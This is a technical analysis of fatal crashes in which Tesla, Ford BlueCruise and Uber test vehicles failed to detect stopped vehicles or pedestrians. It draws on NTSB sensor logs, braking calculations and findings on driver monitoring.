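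Tesla's rule may explain why the car did not brake at Culver City, but no camera data were available, so the NTSB could not determine whether the camera had failed to recognize the truck. The rule applied to an early generation of Tesla's hardware, so it cannot explain why a newer Tesla that uses only cameras missed a stopped vehicle.

### What the ACC standard leaves to manufacturers

The ISO standard exempts stationary targets from its performance requirements, so none of these ACC exclusions conflicts with them. Its basic requirement is for the car to keep its distance from a "forward vehicle", defined as one moving in the same direction on the same roadway, which excludes a broken-down car in the lane.

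ISO (2009), an earlier standard for ACC that works down to a standstill, already included the exemption, and the 2018 edition absorbed that standard. This gives some support to Ford's claim that its concern about false detections is "consistent with the industry", at least in that the industry's standard has long allowed manufacturers to make this choice.

Mopar and Volvo provide the statement that ISO requires for systems designed to ignore stationary targets. Ford's manual does not, which is harder to defend. A Ford driver at 70 mph needs the information just as much as a driver whose system never responds to stationary targets, although Ford could argue that the requirement does not apply because its ACC responds to them at lower speeds. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so omitting the statement would not by itself be illegal.

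### Have the exclusions narrowed?

Volvo's manuals provide the clearest sign of progress. In 2013, the company told S60 drivers that ACC did not brake for slow or stationary vehicles, and that the radar was much worse at detecting vehicles whose speed differed greatly from their own car's. The V60 now uses radar and cameras to stop for slow and stationary vehicles below 44 mph. These are two different models, but the change is too specific to be only a matter of wording.

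Tesla's warning has changed less. In the manual for the Model S in the Culver City crash, Tesla warned that ACC might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph after the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane (a cut-out). By 2021, Tesla was also warning Model X drivers about cut-outs that revealed slow-moving vehicles and about objects only partly in the lane. The current Model 3 manual and Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* for the Cybertruck still include the warning about cut-outs above 50 mph.

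Since version 1.4, Ford has required drivers to have AEB switched on to use BlueCruise, its hands-free system, according to ArcaMax. This requirement does not make ACC respond to more stopped vehicles. The NTSB found that even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the 2024 crashes, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

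Some recent cars perform well with no such cut-off, or with a much higher one. In proving-ground tests by Cellina and colleagues, ACC usually stopped two production cars for a stationary dummy at speeds of up to 120 km/h (75 mph). Ignoring stopped vehicles above 44 or 65 mph is therefore a choice that depends on the system and on how many false alarms its manufacturer will accept.

### Coded rules and legal caution

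Ford's cut-off is almost certainly a rule in the software. The company gave investigators a speed, a definition of the excluded vehicles and a reason, and two agencies describe the cut-off as deliberate. Volvo's 44 mph limit is probably also a software rule, since the manual describes different behavior above and below that speed.

Tesla's 50 mph figure looks more like general caution. Tesla warns that ACC "may not" brake, "especially" above 50 mph, which leaves open what happens at lower speeds. It also kept the figure when it replaced radar and cameras with cameras alone, although one would expect a limit tuned to the sensors to change with them. The Culver City car was traveling at only 21 mph when the vehicle ahead moved aside, so a driver could not safely assume that the car would stop itself below 50 mph.

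Ram's warning could mean that the software ignores every vehicle it has never detected moving, or that it sometimes brakes for one but Ram prefers not to promise that it will. Track tests could distinguish between these possibilities by repeating the same approach at several speeds, with a target that has never moved and with one that the car has followed to a stop.

Even a confirmed rule explains the behavior of only one function. Ford's cut-off explains why adaptive cruise control did not slow the car at 70 mph, but automatic emergency braking could still have braked and forward collision warning could still have warned the driver. Investigators need the car's recorded data to find out why those two functions did not act in time in a particular crash.

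## The crashes of 2018 and 2019

Of the crashes the NTSB investigated in 2018 and 2019, the one in Culver City is the most informative about stopped vehicles, because the car hit an ordinary vehicle stopped in its lane.

### Culver City, second by second

At 8:40 on the morning of January 22, 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck was parked diagonally across that lane and a highway patrol car was on the shoulder, both with their emergency lights on. They were there because of an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway. The Tesla was following what its driver remembered as a large SUV or pickup. The NTSB reconstructed the last 15 seconds before the crash from data that Tesla had downloaded from the car.

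| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | Situation ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | A first lead vehicle, 9 to 14 m away |
| 7 to 4 s | Steady at 21 mph | A second lead vehicle, with the gap shrinking from 45 to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 s | About 21 mph | The lead vehicle moves into the lane to the right |
| 3 to 0.5 s | Rising from 21 mph | The system detects no vehicle |
| 0.49 s | About 29 mph | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
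| Impact | 30.9 mph | Neither AEB nor the driver has braked |

The driver had set the cruise speed to 80 mph about five minutes earlier, although he later recalled setting it to 65. Once the lead vehicle was gone, adaptive cruise control (ACC) accelerated toward the set speed, as it would on an empty road. As a result, the car hit the truck with more than twice the energy it would have had at 21 mph.

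The Tesla had enough road to stop. If it accelerated steadily, the fire truck was about 44 m away four seconds before impact and 35 m away a second later. A car braking from 21 mph at 3.5 m/s², a rate within the ISO limit for ACC, needs only 13 m. Even after it began to speed up, the Tesla could have avoided the truck by braking at that rate as late as about 1.5 seconds before impact, or at 1 g as late as about 0.6 seconds before. The system detected the truck slightly later than that, when it was less than 7 m away. Instant full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph. In practice the impact would have been somewhat faster, because brakes take a moment to build up force.

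The system therefore had roughly 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to recognize the truck and still stop gently. Distance was less of a problem than it is at highway speed. In the example camera described earlier, even a car 40 m away would be 59 pixels wide, and a fire truck is wider. The Tesla's camera may have had a different lens, but the truck almost certainly appeared large enough to recognize.

### Why a cut-out is so difficult

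The NTSB describes the Culver City crash as a cut-out scenario, in which the sensors have little time to detect the stopped vehicle and have never tracked it moving. Several car models did poorly when Euro NCAP tested approaches to stationary vehicles in 2018.

ACC can make the situation worse. While it is following another vehicle, it slows when that vehicle's driver brakes. If the driver steers around an obstacle instead, ACC no longer has a slower vehicle to follow, just as the road becomes more dangerous. At Culver City, the lead vehicle was already slowing before it changed lanes. An attentive driver might have taken that as a sign of trouble ahead, but ACC responded only by keeping its distance.

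The cut-out also makes the driver less useful as a backup. A tall vehicle ahead blocks the driver's view as well as the sensors', and a driver who has stopped paying attention may not notice the lane change or the stopped vehicle it reveals. The Culver City driver told investigators that he noticed the lead vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire truck.

### Mountain View: steering into a barrier

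Two months later, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car was in a carpool lane on US Highway 101 when it moved left into the gore area, the paved wedge between the highway and an exit lane. It struck a crash attenuator, a cushion that normally absorbs some of the energy of an impact, but a previous crash had already crushed it.

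*NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies* (Poland, 2022) describes the seconds before the crash. About eight seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another vehicle at 64 mph and was 228 m from the attenuator. Two seconds later, it was steering left. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph. It hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph.

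This resembles a cut-out, except that the Tesla left its lane while the lead vehicle continued. But Autopilot's first mistake was in steering. Poland attributes this error partly to poor lane markings on the right side of the gore. If the car had stayed in its lane, it would have been correct not to brake for the attenuator.

Once the car was heading for the barrier, adaptive cruise control had almost no room to stop it. The Tesla was 114 m from the barrier's attenuator when it stopped detecting a lead vehicle, and stopping from 62 mph at 3.5 m/s² takes 110 m. Emergency braking at 1 g could have prevented the crash even if it had started only about 1.5 seconds before the car would have hit. Neither forward collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated, according to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*.

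The system may not have been able to recognize the attenuator at any distance. A camera network trained to find vehicles would have been unlikely to detect a fixed structure, and a crushed attenuator may not even look like other attenuators. In a comment on the blog post *NTSB lets us look inside a new Tesla accident*, a reader argued that even a radar with a resolution of 5 degrees should have detected the attenuator's bright echo moving toward the center of its view. At 114 m, 5 degrees covers 10 m, or nearly three lanes, but at 45 m it covers only 4 m. If the reader's figure is right, the radar could not have determined that the attenuator was in the car's path in time for ACC to respond, but it might have done so in time for AEB.

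Another reader suggested that Tesla used a map of known stationary radar echoes, built up by cars driving the same route, and that the map might have had a gap in the gore because cars do not normally drive there. This is speculation, but a system that learns to ignore harmless structures along a road must also detect when the car has left the usual path.

### Delray Beach: a moving truck with a stationary echo

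On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the side of a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The truck was crossing a divided highway from a private driveway. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the car's speed as 69 mph and the truck's as about 11 mph. Because the truck was moving across the car's path, it would have looked much like a stationary object to a forward-facing radar.

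The part of the truck directly ahead was moving sideways, which does not affect the Doppler shift, so the car closed on it at 30.8 m/s (69 mph), the same speed at which it would approach a bridge. For parts farther to the side, the closing speed differed slightly from that of a stationary object. Three seconds before impact, the point that the car would hit was 92 m ahead and 15 m to the side. The car was closing on it at 31.2 m/s, compared with 30.4 m/s for a signpost in the same direction. A radar can measure a difference of 0.8 m/s, but the software must also allow for errors in the angle and in the car's own speed, so it may classify the truck as stationary.

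Poland also lists the "free space" beneath the trailer among the challenges for the system. The Tesla passed through this space, but the trailer sheared off its roof. A trailer that spans the road with open space below can resemble an overpass, particularly to a radar that measures height poorly.

Crossing traffic also requires prediction. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, so on a truck of typical length, the front of the cab had crossed the car's path less than three seconds earlier, when the car was between 80 and 90 m away. ACC needs about 136 m to stop from 69 mph, so it would have had to predict the truck's path while the truck was still on the driveway. AEB needs about 48 m, so it could in principle have waited to brake until the truck was in the way.

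In May 2016, a Model S using an earlier version of Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph when it hit a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The Model S driver died. The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car's systems were not designed to identify the crossing truck and did not identify it. The car neither warned the driver nor braked. The sight line gave the driver up to 10.4 seconds, which was enough time to react.

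None of the manufacturers that NHTSA contacted had designed automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic through the 2016 model year. NHTSA tested a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The agency concluded that Tesla's crash avoidance systems had no design defect.

The truck in the Williston crash was moving, and the NTSB explained that the car did not stop because the truck was crossing its path. Carrier Management (2019), citing the NTSB, nevertheless wrote that the car "wasn't designed to stop for such stationary objects". Better recognition of parked cars from behind would not necessarily help a system detect the side of a trailer, so Williston and Delray Beach are weak evidence about why systems miss stopped vehicles.

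### Other crashes into stopped vehicles

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The agency confirmed that each Tesla had Autopilot or adaptive cruise control on as it approached. Four of the crashes happened in 2018 or 2019, in Culver City, Laguna Beach, Norwalk and Cloverdale.

The only death in the eleven crashes on NHTSA's list occurred near Cloverdale, Indiana, on December 29, 2019. A fire truck responding to an earlier crash was stopped across the left lane of Interstate 70 with its lights flashing, according to the state police statement in Bloomberg's *NHTSA Probing Fatal Crash of Tesla and Fire Truck in Indiana*. A Tesla Model 3 hit the truck. The car's driver was injured, and his wife, the passenger, died.

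The other crash that Insurance Journal (2020) mentions, in which a Model 3 rear-ended a parked vehicle, is probably the one in Norwalk, Connecticut, on December 10. Neither crash has a public timeline like the one for Culver City. They confirm that the same kind of crash happened again with a newer model, but not that it happened for the same reason.

The Laguna Beach crash is even weaker evidence. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA removed that crash from its group of emergency-scene collisions because the Tesla had hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. A collision with a fire truck in San Jose in August 2018 is on neither list. Police arrested the driver on suspicion of drunk driving. He said he thought Autopilot was on, but Tesla did not confirm it.

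The crashes described so far all involve Teslas, partly because NHTSA was investigating Tesla. Other systems could also fail to respond to a stopped vehicle, as in a pileup in Pennsylvania on January 5, 2020. A bus overturned on a curve at night and blocked the highway, and three trucks and a car were involved in the crashes that followed. All three trucks had forward collision avoidance systems. One was not working, and Poland reports that the other two did not activate before the crash.

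The NTSB found that the circumstances were probably beyond what the systems could handle. Graham (2023), in *Is Automated Driving Part of a Safe System Approach?*, lists the curve, the weather and the orientation of the bus among the difficulties. One truck driver described the overturned bus as a "black wall", so the scene was hard for a person to interpret too. Because the crash had so many possible causes, it is poor evidence for any one of them, but it is consistent with the concern that the software may not recognize a vehicle lying on its side.

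### Tempe: withholding the brakes to avoid false alarms

It is uncertain how much the wish to avoid false alarms contributed to the Tesla crashes, but Uber's engineers had explicitly chosen to delay emergency braking for that reason before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On March 18, 2018, one of the company's test vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car, a modified Volvo with a developmental automated driving system, carried lidar as well as radar and cameras. Uber expected the person behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene.

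The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But the system repeatedly reclassified her, alternating between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It also treated unknown objects as static. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as stationary beside the car's path when she was walking steadily into it.

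The system recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such situations, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

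Uber's limits on automatic braking mattered more than the one-second delay. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase faster than 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. If the system could not avoid a collision within those limits, it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. By the time it detected the emergency, it could no longer avoid the woman within the limits, so even without the delay it would only have slowed gradually.

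Braking as hard as those limits allowed would have taken about 8 mph off the car's speed in the last 1.2 seconds. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in about 21 m, and it was about 22 m from the point of impact. Even a short delay in the brakes would have used up that margin, but the car would still have hit at a much lower speed.

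Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own AEB to keep the radars from interfering with each other and to prevent conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the simulations, its AEB avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are optimistic, but they suggest that a production system could have responded usefully when Uber's more elaborate one did not.

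Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those followed unnecessary braking. After the Tempe crash, Uber allowed the system to brake to make unavoidable collisions less severe.

The Tempe crash is direct evidence that engineers sometimes accept missed detections to prevent false alarms, and that they may do so through rules applied after the sensors have detected the hazard. The design relied on an attentive operator, but the operator was looking at a phone. The crash does not explain why production cars miss stopped vehicles, because both the system and the victim were so different.

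### Did the radar discard the fire truck?

The day after the Culver City crash became news, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018) reported that it was not clear why the sensors had missed the fire truck. Within months, a popular explanation in the press was that radar software discards stationary objects. Ars Technica's *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers* (2018) said that cars are "programmed to ignore stationary objects at higher speeds" and linked this to the Mountain View crash. Collision Repair Mag went further and wrote that Tesla's sensors "only pick up objects that are moving".

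Tesla's cars could sense stationary objects, contrary to Collision Repair Mag's account. The Culver City car detected one and warned its driver, although much too late. According to the NTSB's Williston report, Tesla had designed the emergency braking system of that period to recognize stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, and in NHTSA's track tests the system avoided most rear-end crashes. When NHTSA later reviewed sixteen crashes at emergency and road maintenance scenes, it found that forward collision warning had activated in most of them and automatic emergency braking in about half.

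Ars Technica's version is more plausible. Some manufacturers do design ACC not to respond to stopped vehicles at high speed, as Ford later confirmed for the Mustang Mach-E, and the Mountain View car was travelling fast enough for such a rule to apply. But the public record of that crash does not include a list of what the radar detected, so it does not show whether the software discarded an echo from the attenuator. The camera may instead have failed to recognize the attenuator.

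High speed does not explain the Culver City crash well. It may have seemed a natural explanation at first because early reports had the speed wrong. Fortune (2018) reproduced a tweet from the local firefighters that put the Tesla at 65 mph, well above the 50 mph in Tesla's warning about cut-outs. The recorded impact speed was less than half the speed in the tweet.

Tesla's software could still have discarded the echo at low speed, for example by holding back a stationary radar detection until the camera confirmed it. But the half-second warning is equally consistent with a camera that was slow to recognize a truck parked at an angle. Both sensors may also have detected the truck earlier, with the tracking software taking too long to confirm it. In each case, the recorded result would be acceleration, a late warning and no emergency braking.

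The lack of emergency braking is also inconclusive. Tesla's AEB needed the radar and camera to agree, and one of them may not have confirmed the truck. Or AEB may have had too little time to act.

According to the Williston report, the 2015 Model S with ACC on could brake for an object that its camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. The Culver City car had the same generation of hardware and probably had this feature. If so, its camera only had to detect the fire truck, not recognize it as a vehicle, which makes slow classification a less complete explanation for the crash.

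Investigators would need timestamped radar detections and camera images from the four seconds before impact to choose between these explanations. The NTSB had no camera data. The Culver City evidence therefore shows that detection came too late, but not whether the radar, the camera or the rule for combining them was responsible.

### Probable causes and Tesla's reply

The NTSB attributed the Culver City crash to the driver's failure to respond, which it blamed on inattention and overreliance on the system. It also cited the design of Autopilot, which let him stop paying attention, and his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against. The driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. During 29 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds.

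When the car hit the truck, it had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 3 minutes and 41 seconds. The software displayed no reminder during that time because traffic was slow. Above 45 mph on a divided highway, it would display one after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, but between 8 and 25 mph it waited ten minutes.

The NTSB put more emphasis on the car in the Mountain View crash, naming Autopilot's steering into the gore area as part of the probable cause, along with the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and likely distraction by a phone game. For Delray Beach and Williston, it listed the truck drivers' failure to yield first, then the Tesla drivers' inattention. In the Delray Beach case, it also faulted Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for not developing a way to verify that manufacturers prevent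 such use.

The Delray Beach driver switched on Autopilot 9.9 seconds before impact. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reports that he was apparently not steering for the last eight seconds. A long, uneventful period on Autopilot during that trip therefore cannot explain his inattention, although he may have learned to trust the system on earlier trips.

These findings explain why the drivers did not prevent the crashes, which matters most for a system that requires supervision. They do much less to explain why the cars did not respond by themselves. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the fire truck, but the driver's distraction did not affect what the radar or camera detected.

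Tesla also focused on the driver in its replies. After the Culver City crash, the company said that Autopilot was only for a fully attentive driver. When the NTSB published its findings, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that its own data showed drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Even if that is true, it does not answer the NTSB's findings, because a system can reduce crashes overall and still be bad at detecting parked trucks. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

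After the Mountain View crash, Tesla pointed to the missing or damaged safety shield, or attenuator, on the barrier (Krisher, 2018, *Tesla*). The NTSB agreed that the damaged attenuator had made the driver's injuries worse. It criticized the California Highway Patrol for not reporting the damage and the state transportation department for problems with timely repairs. But the damage does not explain why the car steered toward the barrier.

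Tesla said in a statement quoted by The Trucker that it had adjusted the timing of the reminders and the conditions that triggered them. By August 2019, Autopilot displayed a reminder after two minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds below 25 mph. Under that setting, the Culver City driver would have received a reminder well before the lead vehicle changed lanes, and might have looked up in time. The change would not have helped the car detect the truck sooner.

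## Two 2024 crashes with recorded sensor data

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stopped vehicles at night while their drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, one hit a Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. In Philadelphia on March 3, another hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both of them died. In both crashes, neither the Ford's systems nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the collision.

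The Philadelphia car recorded what its combined radar and camera data showed in the last two seconds before the crash, information the Culver City investigators never had.

### Philadelphia: the last two seconds

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone on Interstate 95, where the speed limit was 45 mph. The Elantra and the Prius were stopped in the left lane on a right-hand curve. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around them, and its driver then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford's BlueCruise module stored data on the lead vehicle five times a second, and the NTSB later published that data. In the table, the Elantra's distance is calculated from the Ford's speed until 0.6 seconds before impact and taken from the log after that.

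| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle in the log | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | 64 to 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | None | None |
| 0.4 s | 15 m | Stationary | None |
| 0.2 s | 8 m | Stationary | None |
| Impact | 0 m | Stationary | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which by then was in the center lane just beyond the Elantra. After it disappeared from the log, the system registered no vehicle for about a second, although the Ford was heading straight for a stopped one.

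At about the same moment, it became too late for automatic emergency braking (AEB) to prevent the crash. Stopping from 71 mph at 1 g takes 51 m, or about 55 m if the brakes need 0.2 seconds to reach full force, so braking had to start about 1.7 seconds before impact. Instant full braking one second before impact would still have cut the impact speed to about 44 mph. The same braking when the Elantra first appeared in the log would have cut it only to about 61 mph.

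The forward camera never reported a threat, but an image it saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with what looks like a person standing beside it. The saved image is only 120 by 160 pixels, and the detection software presumably worked from a sharper one. In the example camera described earlier, the Elantra would have been about 75 pixels wide at that distance, so its size in the image probably wasn't the problem. The log does not show whether the software missed the car or recognized it but didn't treat it as a threat. The system would not have braked for the person either, because Ford's AEB responds to pedestrians only at speeds up to 50 mph.

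Since the camera reported no threat, the NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone. However, Ford says forward collision warning (FCW) can act on radar alone for moving objects, but here the car requested a late warning about a stationary one. The camera may have contributed by then, or the rule may be less strict than Ford describes. The module does not record whether the warning sounded. If it did, the driver had at most 0.2 seconds to respond.

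### Would a lower threshold have helped?

The Ford's confidence score runs from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The Elantra scored 0 in every logged reading. FCW has no such threshold, which helps explain why the Ford requested a warning but not braking.

A lower AEB threshold would not have prevented the crash. The logged score was 0, so the car would not have braked even if Ford had set the threshold to 1 and let AEB act on any detection at all. It would still have hit the Elantra at about 61 mph.

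The more serious failure was that the Elantra did not appear in the log sooner. A different threshold, applied earlier in the processing, could have caused the delay. For example, the software might withhold a stationary radar echo until the camera confirms it or until the echo appears in several scans. The log does not show whether the software had such a rule.

The score is also hard to interpret. It was 0 for the Genesis too, which the system had evidently detected, and 0 when there was no lead vehicle. It may measure confidence that there is a threat, rather than that there is a vehicle, or 0 may be the default value.

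### What the log leaves out

The Ford tracks several objects at once, but the module records only the lead vehicle. The radar could therefore have received an echo from the Elantra even when the module recorded "no vehicle". The software could have attributed that echo to something beside the road.

The location makes this plausible, because the Elantra's left rear tire was close to the shoulder line and a steel barrier stood on the other side of the 1.4 m shoulder. From 64 m away, that gap covers only 1.2 degrees, which is too narrow for many car radars to resolve, and both objects had almost the same Doppler shift. The curve could have caused a similar error. It shifted the lane sideways by more than a meter over 64 m, so a poor prediction of the Ford's path could have placed the Elantra partly outside that path. The NTSB did not attribute the miss to either explanation, and testing them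 would require the radar's individual detections.

The NTSB also could not determine whether this was a cut-out scenario. Two seconds before impact, the Genesis had left the lane and passed the rear of the Elantra, but the log starts too late to show when it moved over. With no traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible for about five seconds at the Ford's speed. Depending on when the Genesis moved, the sensors had a clear view for between just over two seconds and nearly five. In principle, that was enough time for AEB to stop the car. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) would not have slowed for the Elantra in any case, because ACC does not respond to stationary vehicles above a certain speed, which the Ford was exceeding.

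### San Antonio: a clear view but no sensor log

The San Antonio crash is in some ways the better example of a missed stationary vehicle. It happened on a straight, dry, lit stretch of Interstate 10. The line of sight to the Honda was about 400 m, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Police video and marks on a bulb filament suggest at least some of the Honda's rear lights were on.

A Chevrolet changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, its driver estimated. The NTSB concluded that the Chevrolet had not been directly ahead of the Ford. The Honda therefore did not suddenly come into view, unlike the fire truck in Culver City. Both ACC and AEB had enough distance to stop the Ford.

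The BlueCruise module in this car recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were still flashing when police arrived. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. Data from two other modules show that AEB was switched on and that the car never requested emergency braking. These data include no radar or camera detections, so the system could have failed at any step from sensing the Honda to deciding to brake.

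### Were the crashes beyond the system's capabilities?

Ford did not expect current AEB to brake in these conditions, partly because of the high speed, the darkness and the maneuvers of nearby vehicles. The NTSB similarly found that both crashes were "likely outside the capabilities" of the cars' FCW and AEB.

This finding is limited because the NTSB did not test the systems at highway speed at night. It relied on official tests, in which the Mach-E had performed well but at much lower speeds. Those tests do not show whether the car could have detected the Honda or the Elantra in time.

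Ford's explanation also fits Philadelphia better than San Antonio, where the road was lit and the Chevrolet had moved away at least five seconds earlier. The two cars that Cellina and colleagues tested did better at similar speeds, but they were newer than the Mach-Es, and a test track has far fewer objects that could cause false alarms.

The NTSB named the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause of the San Antonio crash. It did not name a similar inability as a cause in Philadelphia, even though the log from that crash is more direct evidence of a miss. It blamed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to limit it, and found that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

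The Ford's speed made the late detection more dangerous. If the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph and had braked fully when the Elantra was 15 m away, it would have hit the Elantra at under 25 mph instead of about 61. But that assumes the system's confidence in the detection would have been high enough to trigger braking.

### Why the drivers did not respond

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the navigation screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. He looked at the road between those glances and just before the crash, for a total of one second and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

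The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter at the time of the crash, roughly twice the state's limit of 0.08. Tests also found cannabis, but the level did not show when she had used it. An image from inside the car two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone. Investigators could not examine her phone, so the NTSB described phone use only as likely.

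Even sober, attentive people often miss hazards they do not expect. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Kosovicheva and others in which participants briefly viewed road scenes and missed 57 percent of the hazards when only 1 percent of scenes contained one. Stopped cars on nearly empty highways are also rare, so engineers require strong evidence before the system brakes, and drivers are less likely to notice the cars the system misses.

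### Driver monitoring as the backstop

If a manufacturer accepts that its system will miss some stopped vehicles, it needs a way to keep the driver ready to respond. In hands-free BlueCruise, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head for this purpose.

The system warns a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds straight. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. But a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances restarted it, and the system rated him as attentive until the crash.

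Euro NCAP's stricter criteria call for a warning after three seconds of looking away, or after a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the driver has to look at the road for two seconds to restart the count. The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This seems slightly too high, because it includes a long glance that triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash, so most of that glance came before the 30-second period. The recorded data support about 10 to 13 seconds, which is still enough to call for a warning under Euro NCAP's criteria.

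An earlier warning might not have prevented the crash, though. The driver received another alert eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 270 m ahead and in clear view. He apparently looked up, since no stronger alert followed, but he soon went back to the screen. The alert was a reminder to watch the road and did not warn him of the stopped car.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds. To find out whether she could have been looking at a phone, NTSB investigators had another person sit in her position in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield. When he looked at the same spot without a phone, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

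The test showed that a driver could use a phone without triggering an alert, but it involved only one person, so it cannot show how often the system makes this mistake. Alcohol might also explain why she did not respond, even if she was looking at the road. Ford designed the system to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, NTSB chair Homendy said she often uses ACC in her own Subaru but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted".

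### Switching off AEB and exceeding the speed limit

The NTSB criticized Ford for letting drivers switch AEB off while using BlueCruise. Removing that option makes sense, because a driver relying on automation may need emergency braking more than usual. But AEB was on in both cars, so that change would not have prevented either crash.

The cars also had Intelligent ACC, a setting that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. In Philadelphia, the Ford was traveling more than 20 mph above the work-zone limit, so the NTSB inferred that the setting was off.

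That inference depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB considered the signs clear enough to read, but none of the car's modules recorded the setting or the detected speed limit.

### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise require AEB and to tighten its speed tolerances. It also asked Ford to improve driver monitoring so that the system adds up short glances away from the road and can tell when a driver is looking at a phone. It recommended that NHTSA, which is separately investigating BlueCruise for a possible defect, require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. It also recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can do.

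Two further recommendations to NHTSA concern crash data. One would require cars to automatically notify their manufacturers of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

The other would require cars to record more about their driver-assistance systems. The European Union already requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB's minimum list covers whether the systems were available and engaged, driver alerts and faults, but not what the radar and camera detected. Even if NHTSA adopted that list, investigators might be unable to explain why a car missed a stopped vehicle.

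The NTSB did not recommend that Ford make AEB better at detecting stopped vehicles. It noted that the new US braking rule addresses both crash scenarios, although at the speeds of these two cars the rule requires only that AEB activate, not that it prevent a collision.

In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days. It is unclear whether any of them has replied.

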